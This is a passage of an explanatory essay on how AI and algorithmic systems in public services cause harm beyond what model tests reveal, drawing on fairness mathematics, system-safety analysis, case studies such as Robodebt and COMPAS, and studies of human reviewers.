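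With invented numbers, the effect on the test score looks like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model's AUC goes up even though twenty more people die within six months. Retraining would not reveal the harm, because a new model would correctly predict that only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more generally that it is always possible to predict social events accurately, however much the predictions influence them, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

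### Why fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam's four fairness measures gave conflicting results about which group its model treated worse. Part of the reason is mathematical, and it emerged from a dispute about COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true at the same time.

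Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. The group contains pN true cases. If the model misses a share m of them, it correctly flags (1 − m)pN people. If its precision is v, there are (1 − v)/v wrong flags for every correct one, so it wrongly flags (1 − m)pN × (1 − v)/v people. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who are not true cases gives the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

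If two groups have the same precision and the same share of missed cases but different base rates, their false-positive rates cannot be equal. With the other two measures fixed, the false-positive rate is proportional to the number of people who reoffend divided by the number who don't. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so this ratio was 0.51/0.49 = 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.39/0.61 = 0.64 for white defendants. If precision and the share of missed cases were equal, the false-positive rate would have to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The real gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

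The equation proves that when base rates differ between two groups, a model that catches some true cases and wrongly flags some people cannot have the same precision, false-positive rate and share of missed cases in both. It does not show which measure is right. It also takes the base rates as given, although reoffending figures come from police and court records, which may be biased.

Nor does it prove that every attempt to fix one measure makes another worse. Lighthouse Reports wrote that the wider gap in the false discovery rate after Amsterdam corrected its model was "mathematically guaranteed", but it was not. Suppose a model works badly for group B because the agency keeps poor records on its members, and the agency then improves those records:

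| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Share flagged | 31% | 46% | 41% |
| Precision | 77% | 61% | 78% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| True cases missed | 20% | 30% | 20% |

Every gap between the groups shrinks, even though the base rates still differ. Trade-offs are more likely when developers adjust the weights or the threshold without giving the model better information.

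The groups in this example also end up nearly equal on most measures. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) found that an agency that tolerates small differences can often choose from many models that come close to equality on precision, false-positive rate and missed cases at once, even when the groups' base rates differ moderately. Near-equality was easier to achieve when the agency could select only a few people. But a small difference in percentage points can hide a large ratio. False-positive rates of 1% and 1.6% differ by only 0.6 points, but innocent people in one group are 60% more likely to be flagged.

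### What better model tests can fix

Base rates are the easiest problem to fix. Developers can test on a sample with the same mix of cases as the service will handle, or use the formula to recalculate precision. They can also report the detection rate, the precision and the number of alerts at the threshold the agency will use. Separate results for each group would show whether the model works badly for some people, provided the sample includes people the developers left out of the training data.

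Testing on data from a later year or another place can show whether a model still performs well under some kinds of change. Van Calster and colleagues call this external validation. These tests cannot cover changes that have not happened yet, so an agency has to repeat them after the model goes into use.

Selective labels are harder to deal with, because no calculation can fully replace outcomes that nobody observed. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest assuming a plausible range for the missing outcomes and training the model for the worst case within that range. In their lending simulations, this worked almost as well as training with every outcome known, but the method depends on choosing a good range. The alternative is to investigate a random sample of people the model did not flag. When true cases are rare, the sample must be very large. The child-welfare model missed about 81 cases among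 every 95,000 children without an alert, so checking 1,000 of those children would find about one missed case. The checks would also intrude on hundreds of families who had given no cause for concern.

A test on past cases cannot measure what happens when staff act on the model's predictions, because the staff who decided those cases didn't have them. A hospital could test the radiotherapy model on records from ten other hospitals, get an excellent score each time and still harm its patients by using it. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should study how a model changes decisions and how those decisions affect people's lives.

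## How do failures arise outside the model?

A public service can harm people even if its model makes no more mistakes than its developers expected. Engineers have long studied a similar problem in spacecraft, ships and chemical plants, where serious accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Their field, system safety, also provides ways to trace how harm arises from the staff, rules and deadlines around a model.

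### Accidents without a broken part

NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999. It had engines to slow its descent and sensors in its legs to detect the ground. Unfolding the legs normally set off brief false signals from the sensors. The software was programmed to shut down the engines when the sensors signalled a landing, and the false signals caused it to do so about 40 metres above the surface.

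*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) uses this crash to distinguish reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification. Safety means the absence of unacceptable losses, and it depends on how the parts work together. The legs and the software were both reliable, but the designers had not considered how one would affect the other.

The parts of a system can include people. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, the first officer had left the deck early to keep to the schedule, and the captain could not see the doors and had no warning light. The people who designed the ship, planned the port and set the timetable had all made decisions without knowing how those decisions would combine.

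*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies these ideas to AI. A person or software controlling a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, the power to act, feedback and an accurate picture of the process. Dobbe argues that the Dutch childcare benefits system used information it should not have had, lacked safeguards and took no account of what a false accusation would do to a family. Dobbe also says AI was central to the scandal, a stronger claim than the parliamentary inquiries made.

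Systems also tend to become riskier over time, especially when managers are under pressure to cut costs. Staff find shortcuts that seem harmless and gradually move away from the procedure the designers intended. A good test result at launch can therefore become less informative even if nobody changes the model.

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a related argument. A criminal can ask a language model for an email about an urgent deadline, then add a link to a malicious website. Because the model never receives the link, it cannot refuse all such requests without also refusing to write ordinary emails.

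Their essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they say the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents. Most of the harm in public services was not deliberate, but context matters there too. When a fraud score wrongly flags someone, one agency might make a five-minute phone call, while another might stop the person's benefit and leave them without a month's rent. Testing the score can't show which of these will happen.

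Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model. That is surely right, and Narayanan and Kapoor also think models are worth studying when the danger is that people will rely on wrong answers. New York's business chatbot, for example, needed to give better answers about the law.

### A benefits office that stops payments first

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to look for dangerous interactions before they cause an accident. Its method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the losses to prevent, then works back to the decisions that could cause them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) suggests using STPA on a city's welfare system, with wrongful denial of benefits as the loss to prevent.

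A hypothetical benefits office uses software that flags 1,000 claimants a month and immediately stops their payments. The office writes to each of them asking for proof of eligibility. Staff can review 300 cases a month, in order, and claimants can appeal to a tribunal.

The loss is that an eligible person cannot pay for food or rent. The hazard is a state of the system that leads to this loss in the worst circumstances, which here is an eligible person going more than two weeks without payment. Some people will have savings and come to little harm, but the office cannot control that, so it has to plan for people who have none. Its safety constraint is therefore that no eligible person should go unpaid for more than two weeks.

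The next step is to list the control actions, which are the decisions and commands that affect the hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four ways a control action can be unsafe. Someone may fail to take it, take it when they should not, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time. In this office, the main dangers are:

| Control action | How it can create the hazard | Feedback that should correct it |
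|---|---|---|
| Managers set the threshold and staffing | Flags outnumber reviews | Size of the queue and age of the oldest case |
| Software stops a payment | The claimant is eligible | Results of reviews, with the cause of each error |
| The office sends a letter | It is unclear, late or goes to an old address | Returned letters and the share of people who reply |
| Staff restore a payment | They do so too late or not at all | Number of days each eligible person went unpaid |
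| The tribunal overturns a decision | One person gets paid but the fault continues | Rulings sorted by cause and sent to someone who can change the system |
| Managers pause the system | They wait too long | Number of payments wrongly stopped, with a limit set in advance |

The first row is enough to break the safety constraint. The queue grows by 700 people a month, so after a year it contains 8,400. Someone who joins it then will wait 28 months for a review. The table shows how much difference a better model would make if it still flagged 1,000 people a month:

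| Precision | Queue after a year | Eligible people in the queue | Wait for someone flagged then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8,400 | 4,200 | 28 months |
| 90% | 8,400 | 840 | 28 months |

The better model greatly benefits the 3,360 eligible people it spares, but the other 840 wait just as long. A better model could shorten the queue only by flagging fewer people. The office's model, with a precision of 50%, finds 500 ineligible people a month. A model that found the same 500 with a precision of 90% would flag about 556 people, still 256 more than staff could review.

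The queue also delays feedback to managers. Suppose a fault enters the software after six months. Because staff take cases in order, they will not reach the first affected person for another 14 months. By then, the software will have flagged 14,000 more people. Complaints or appeals might reveal the fault sooner. Staff could also check a random sample of each month's new flags.

The office could solve the problem by flagging only 300 people a month, or by having staff review each case before the payment stops. It could also program the software to restart any payment that nobody has reviewed within two weeks, which would satisfy the safety constraint even with a poor model. The office would keep paying some ineligible people, so the office rather than claimants would bear the cost of its slow reviews.

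STPA identifies what could go wrong but not how often it will. The office would still need to test its model to learn whether 4,200 eligible people were waiting or 840. Leveson and Thomas, who helped develop STPA, write that it has found more causes of accidents than older methods in every comparison, and at lower cost, but their handbook gives no figures.

### Seven recurring failures

The same few failures appear again and again in the welfare, policing, health and language-model cases:

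| Failure | Examples |
|---|---|
| An agency applies an unlawful or wrong rule to many people | Robodebt's income averaging; the Dutch all-or-nothing repayment rule |
| People have to prove their innocence | Robodebt; MiDAS; British child benefit |
| Reviews or appeals cannot keep up | Medicare's WISeR pilot; Telangana's ration-card checks |
| Staff use a system beyond its tested purpose or population | Smart Check on ordinary applicants; Copilot as a source of police intelligence |
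| An agency or supplier changes a system without retesting it | HMRC's longer form and older travel data; the Arkansas software that ignored diabetes |
| Nobody is clearly responsible | The face match that a mailing list passed to police in Maryland |
| Warnings do not reach anyone able to stop the system | The Robodebt tribunal rulings that DHS treated as individual cases |

One failure can hide another. If an agency counts people who never reply to its letters as ineligible, as HMRC apparently did, its figures will look better when more of its letters fail to get a reply.

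Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe similar patterns in industrial and financial disasters. One is a culture in which staff hide bad news or managers reject it. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank. The bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later, losses from rising rates helped trigger its collapse.

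Warnings about Robodebt did reach ministers, so better communication alone would not have stopped it. Kroll and colleagues argue that allowing staff to raise concerns achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand which concerns will be decisive. In the hypothetical benefits office, the fixed limit on wrongly stopped payments would serve as that agreement, provided managers could not increase it.

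Kroll and colleagues also describe a pattern of passing responsibility down to the people who operate a system. A supplier can say that an official makes the final decision, while the official relies on the supplier's software. Each can then blame the other, and neither may have the information or authority to fix the fault.

The seven failures come from cases that people investigated because something had gone wrong. Agencies whose systems have caused no known harm may also have slow appeals or untested updates. Without comparing these agencies with those in the investigated cases, nobody can say how much each failure raises the risk of harm.

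### How the list compares with other research

For *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. Hoffmann identifies six causes. Three are intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but has harmful side effects where an organisation uses it.

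ShotSpotter in Chicago is one of Hoffmann's examples of integration harm. A 2024 evaluation found that its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911 and became less likely to make an arrest. This could happen even if every alert were for real gunfire, because responding to the alerts would still leave fewer officers free to answer calls.

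In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann found that AI failures contributed to 89, more than any other cause. This may not count against the idea that most harm arises outside the model, because Hoffmann defines an AI failure broadly, as any error, malfunction, loss of performance or bias, and one incident can have several causes. The category includes wrongful arrests after face matches, although police decided to act on those matches, and the Arkansas care cuts, most of which the state intended.

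The sample includes private companies as well as public services. The database relies on press reports, and Hoffmann acknowledges that reporters may overlook integration harm because it is less spectacular. The 89 incidents are good evidence that models often fail, but they do not show what share of the harm in public services better models would prevent.

Most of the seven failures in public services would probably count as integration harm. That category is a useful reminder that a working system can still hurt people, but it is too broad to help an agency decide what to fix. For example, an agency with a slow appeals process needs more staff or fewer flags, while one with an unlawful rule needs to drop the rule. Hoffmann's list does cover misuse and attacks, which are not among the seven failures.

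In two school projects, an institution noticed its limits before it expanded a system. Legara and colleagues, who work at the Philippine education department's AI research centre, describe the photograph tool for measuring young pupils and a second tool that analyses recordings of children reading aloud and looks for signs that a child may have trouble learning. The second tool replaced an earlier project that the team had to abandon because the data it needed did not exist.

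Both tools showed technical promise, but neither has gone beyond a limited trial. Before wider use of the speech tool, internal reviewers wanted a comparison with the existing way of screening children, limits on who could see the scores, and a way to refer children for help. They also wanted rules on consent and how long to keep the recordings, and protection against labels that could stigmatise a child.

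Legara and colleagues turn this experience into five questions. They ask whether the tool fits the agency's approvals and working routines, whether the agency can get the necessary data, whether it has qualified people to review the results, whether funding will continue after the pilot, and whether the legal basis is clear. The answers help the agency decide whether to stop, run a limited pilot or expand.

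The invented benefits office would fail the question about reviewers before it stopped any payments. But the five questions come from only two projects, both described by people involved in the work, and the paper does not claim to have validated them. One obstacle was also technical rather than institutional. The photograph tool needed training data from a wider range of schools, a problem that an ordinary model test could reveal.

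The projects stalled, which delayed any benefit to children but may also have prevented harm. Australia and Michigan went ahead despite similar gaps in their ability to check results.

### Would ordinary testing have been enough?

One objection to this theory is that ordinary testing and lawful administration would have been enough to prevent many of the disasters. The next table sorts the earlier cases by what testing did or could have done. "No proper test" means no adequate test is on the public record, though an agency may have run one without publishing it. "Warning" means a test or pilot revealed a serious problem, sometimes after people had already been affected. "Harm elsewhere" means the model, as far as anyone knows, performed about as tests would predict.

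| Case | Group | What testing did or could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No proper test | Comparing averages with payslips would have exposed false debts |
| MiDAS | No proper test | Checking a few findings would have exposed false accusations |
| Dutch childcare benefits | No proper test | Could have exposed unequal selection, but not changed the repayment rule |
| South African grant | No proper test | Could have measured wrongful refusals, but not improved appeals |
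| Telangana ration cards | No proper test | Could have exposed false matches |
| Fraud scores in Rotterdam, France and Dutch student grants | No proper test | Could have exposed unequal selection |
| Arkansas care hours | No proper test | Could have caught the coding errors, but not prevented the intended cuts |
| Crime predictions in Plainfield | No proper test | Would have needed a comparison with analysts' choices |
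| ShotSpotter | No proper test | Would have needed sounds whose source the testers knew |
| Copilot at West Midlands Police | No proper test | Could not have stopped staff using it without authorisation |
| AI notes in social work | No proper test | Comparing notes with recordings could expose invented statements |
| Deloitte's Australian review | No proper test | Looking up the references would have exposed the errors |
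| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Warning | The city stopped after its pilot |
| DWP's advances model | Warning | DWP kept the model and promised to retrain it |
| UK police face database | Warning | Police chiefs raised the threshold, then reversed the change |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Warning | Epic released a new version, but some hospitals still had the old one |
| Robot Laura | Warning | Auditors recommended recalibrating it |
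| New York's MyCity chatbot | Warning | The city left it online until 2026 |
| British child benefit | Harm elsewhere | HMRC moved a payroll check that had protected people in the trial |
| US arrests after face matches | Harm elsewhere | Police treated a resemblance as proof of identity |
| London's live cameras | Harm elsewhere | False alerts were rare, but officers threatened a misidentified man with arrest |
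| Buenos Aires face recognition | Harm elsewhere | Officials searched for people they had no right to look for |
| US hospital algorithm | Harm elsewhere | It predicted cost well, but cost was a poor measure of need |

Some cases could go in more than one group. For example, HMRC's trial had already stopped payments to many eligible people, which could count as a warning. The table leaves out nH Predict, WISeR and Sweden's parental-benefit model because too little is public about how they performed in tests. It also covers only well-documented cases, so the size of each group is weak evidence about public services in general.

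The objection is right about many of the worst cases. Staff later reversed 85% of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone, so a check of 20 would have turned up about 17 false accusations. A similar check of payslips would have exposed Robodebt's errors. Several of the systems, including Robodebt and the Buenos Aires searches, were also unlawful, which was reason enough not to use them, even without a theory of accidents.

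A test protects people only if someone acts on the result. Tests gave warning in six cases, but only Amsterdam is known to have stopped using its system soon afterwards. Robodebt's officials carried on for years despite legal advice and tribunal rulings against them, so they might have ignored a bad test result too.

Most of lawful administration also lies outside the model, including the rule the agency applies, the evidence it needs before it acts, and a real chance to appeal. Someone who thinks lawful administration would have prevented the disasters therefore accepts that a model test is not enough. They disagree with Dobbe mainly about whether agencies need special methods to find the other faults.

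The most obvious faults probably do not arise outside the model. Only a few of these cases fit Leveson's clearest kind of accident, in which every part meets its specification. The hospital algorithm is one, because it did exactly what its developers had asked. Most of the others involved an unlawful rule, an untested program or an ignored warning.

The case for system-safety methods is stronger when each decision looks reasonable by itself. HMRC had reasons to use temporary staff and to spare them a check they would find difficult. The danger came from moving that check while still stopping payments at the start. Finding that danger would have required examining the staffing plan and the order of the steps together, and a test of the match would have included neither.

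## Do the people who use AI outputs catch its errors?

HMRC told auditors that staff, not software, stopped each child benefit payment, and other agencies respond similarly to concerns about their models. But the person making the final decision protects the public only if they notice when the model is wrong and act accordingly. Studies of whether people do this in courts, health care and a child-protection office have produced very different results.

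### The case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, which an agency can get around by having someone approve each decision without looking at it. Another 14 stress that staff remain free to disagree with the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement but do not define it. Policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can provide the intended oversight, and Green argues that most of the research suggests they can't.

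One reason people miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of omission, such as a pilot missing a fault because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, such as a doctor ordering needless treatment because software recommended it, despite signs to the contrary. Green cites a study of live face recognition in London in which police thought the software's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and explanations of a machine's output sometimes make people trust wrong advice more.

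People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. In several parts of the US, judges often overrode a risk score's recommendation to release someone, and some were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

Green also argues that the promise of human review makes weak tools look safe. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if a score may not change the sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge. The promise of review also shifts blame to junior staff. After a false face match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed the investigators, although police leaders had chosen to use the technology.

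Agencies often adopt an algorithm because they think it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. There is good reason to doubt that staff can do this when the algorithm does predict better, but sometimes it doesn't.

### Judges with and without a risk score

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score in a randomised trial. After an arrest, a court commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age, criminal history and current charge to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners saw the scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

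Danser, Greiner and colleagues report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024) that commissioners moved modestly towards the PSA-DMF's recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when the commissioner did not. But the rate of new crime was almost the same in both halves of the trial, at 28% with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

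The researchers' best guess is that the PSA was poor at telling risky people from safe ones. They also estimated that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of the people arrested.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used interim data on 1,891 of the cases to compare the accuracy of decisions made by the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. They counted a decision as correct if it required cash bail from someone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who would not have. Accuracy is hard to measure here because nobody knows how a person who had to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond, a problem known as selective labels.

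Randomisation avoids this problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 people. Without the score, the judge gives 750 of them a signature bond, and 150 of those commit a new crime. With the score, the judge gives 700 a signature bond, and 130 do. Because people were assigned at random, both halves should contain about the same number who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge released 600 of them without the score but only 570 with it, so the score led to 30 more needless demands for bail. It also led to 20 fewer releases of people who committed a new crime, so the judge made 10 more errors overall with the score.

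In the real data, the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in 24% when the judge had. In most of these disagreements, the recommendation was harsher than the decision.

The result for the score alone is less exact, because the court never set bail by the score alone. When the judge required cash bail but the score recommended a signature bond, nobody knows which was right. D'Amour explains that the researchers could therefore only work out the range of possible results. That range still showed that using the score alone would have led to needless bail more often than the judge's decisions did. So would using Llama 3, a language model that the researchers asked to decide from the same facts. People disagree about whether it is worse to release an offender or to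 demand bail needlessly, so the researchers tried weighting each error up to 100 times as heavily as the other. They found no weighting at which the data clearly favoured the score.

The judge in this study therefore protected people from a tool that was too harsh, which counts against Green's view that overrides usually make things worse. But these were interim results from one county. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, found hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky, so a small average effect may hide larger effects on some groups. A review of the wider research, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

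### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested people who, unlike judges, are mostly not experts in the decisions they were asked to make. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, received descriptions of medical problems ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website.

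| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, compared with a little under half the time for the control group. About 43% of all participants chose the right level of care, with no significant difference between the two groups.

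In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's first message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final answers were only slightly better, at 39%, so they could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. One participant said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Relins and Birks warn that such persuasiveness weakens human oversight of language models.

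Testing with simulated patients did not reveal the problem. When the researchers had another language model play the patient, that model named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and its scores did not show which scenarios real people would find hard.

The participants were not ill, and someone with real symptoms might try harder or panic. The scoring also favoured longer lists, since a list needed only one correct condition to count as correct. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now long out of date.

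Newer models know more medicine, but that may not help much with naming conditions, since even these older models did so correctly more than 90% of the time on their own. They had more room to improve at recommending the right level of care. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases. The best model got 74% right, and newer models were not better overall.

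OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluated 960 responses and found that the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test forced the model to pick a letter and stopped it from asking questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. They tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, partly with messages written as a patient might write them. None of these tests involved real users, so they cannot show whether people now get more out of a chatbot.

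Better design may solve part of the problem. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four versions drew out more information, for example by asking questions as a doctor would, and the fifth let the user lead. The four were on average 27.6% more accurate than the fifth, measured by whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis the person later reported. This addresses missing information, but the study didn't measure what people decided to do. In Bean and colleagues' trial, many people received a correct suggestion and still didn't use it.

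Even doctors, who should find it easier to recognise a bad answer, can rely too much on a language model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 doctors who made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions with a model's help. The researchers did not warn them that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate, but they also relied on the model when they should not have. Both effects are to be expected from a tool that is usually right, and average accuracy alone would not have shown the false reliance.

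### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence that staff can correct a model comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County. Hotline staff there have used a 20-point family risk score since August 2016 to help decide which child-protection calls to investigate. The fault sometimes made the software read facts about a family as zero, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done.

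Staff used more than the displayed score to decide which cases to investigate. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They were usually right to investigate the underrated cases, since more than half of those families went on to receive services, compared with 15% for the other cases in that range.

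Staff were less good at correcting scores that were too high. The software labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They were less likely to investigate cases that had this label by mistake, but they still investigated 57% of them, compared with 66% of all cases with the label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. The staff heard the call and had the access and time to look up the family's correct records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. They may not have realised that a score was wrong, because a worrying call would have been reason enough to investigate. Their decisions protected some children but did not reveal the fault in the software.

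### Losing the skill to check

New staff who have always had a score may not learn to manage without one, and experienced staff may get out of practice. The most direct evidence of this so far comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and some now use AI that points out suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the study's 19 experienced doctors, at four centres, found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it.

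The study compared 795 procedures with 648 later ones, and chance is unlikely to explain such a large fall. But the study was not randomized, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, a lapse that might be easier to reverse.

Training with AI may help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. This study had only six doctors, so it is weaker evidence than the Polish study of experienced staff. Both findings could be true, because a beginner may learn from seeing what the AI points out, while an expert may stop looking as hard.

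### When is a reviewer a real safeguard?

To catch a model's errors, a reviewer needs information that the model lacks. The hotline staff in Allegheny could draw on the call itself, but an officer checking a face match often has only the two pictures the software has already compared. Using extra information also takes time, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that people under time pressure rely more on machines. An official with 100 cases in a seven-hour day has about four minutes for each, which is enough to read a score but not a family's history.

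Managers can make it easier or harder for staff to disagree with an AI output. Allegheny's staff needed permission to drop high-scoring cases, yet they still dropped about a third of them. Employees of naviHealth risked discipline if patients' stays differed much from the algorithm's prediction, which gave them a strong reason to follow it. Britain's DWP avoids some of this pressure by not telling staff how a case scored.

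Another option is to have staff decide before they see the output. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements. When the AI was wrong, people were more accurate if they had decided before seeing its output. When the AI was right, seeing its output first gave no significant advantage in the larger experiment. Staff therefore seem to lose little accuracy by deciding first, but they must do the full work on every case.

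Whether review helps also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of a model's errors but also changes 5% of its correct outputs to wrong ones:

| Per 1,000 cases | Model wrong in 1% of cases | Model wrong in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 10 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 6 | 120 |
| New errors the reviewer makes | 50 | 40 |
| Errors after review | 54 | 120 |

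With these invented figures, review reduces errors only if the model is wrong in more than about 8% of cases. Reviewers of a very accurate model may come to trust it and catch fewer of its mistakes. An agency can avoid much of this problem by having staff review only the flags, which are often wrong even when the model is accurate overall. The last column illustrates Green's point about weak tools. Review removes 40% of the errors, but 12% of decisions are still wrong, so it would be better to fix the model or stop using it.

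Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. Because of selective labels, a judge can learn of mistaken releases but not of needless detentions. A doctor may not hear about a missed adenoma for years, if ever. Without this feedback, staff cannot learn when to trust the model, and their managers cannot tell whether review is working.

Green is right that a rule requiring a human decision guarantees very little, but the claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is too sweeping. Staff in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores, and the judge in Dane County did better than the score. Both had their own information and experience and were free to disagree. An agency whose staff lack these should not count their approval as a safeguard. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that review works and win public approval before they use an algorithm for important decisions.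 Few agencies have such evidence, and Allegheny County got it only because its software went wrong.

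## What kinds of evaluation find the failures that model tests miss?

Allegheny County found out by accident how well its staff could correct wrong scores. An agency can also find out on purpose. The table lists six methods, starting with the one closest to the model and ending closest to people's lives:

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | Failure it can reveal | Failure it cannot reveal |
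|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation on local data | Errors on the agency's own past cases | Analysts' time | A threshold that doesn't suit local people | Late or faulty live data |
| Silent trial | Errors and number of flags on live cases, with outputs hidden from staff | Weeks or months of delay | Bad data feeds; more flags than staff can handle | Staff misusing the output |
| Test with real users | What people do with the output | Recruiting and observing users | Advice that people misread or ignore | Harm further down the line, such as a slow appeal |
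| Live pilot with a stopping rule | What happens to people in a small deployment | Possible harm to those people | Confusing letters; wrongly stopped payments | Whether people would have done better without the system |
| Randomised or staggered rollout | The difference the system makes to outcomes | Large numbers and long follow-up | Accurate outputs that help nobody | Rare harms; effects of later changes |
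| Monitoring after launch | Errors, complaints and outcomes over time | Permanent staff | Damage from an update or a change in the population | Harm that nobody records |

### Before the outputs affect anyone

Local validation needs only records the agency already has, and it can matter a lot. Epic's sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds at different hospitals. But old records can make a model look more accurate than it would be in use. The record of a blood test may give the time when a nurse took the sample, although the result arrived hours later, so during validation the model gets information that it would not yet have had on the ward.

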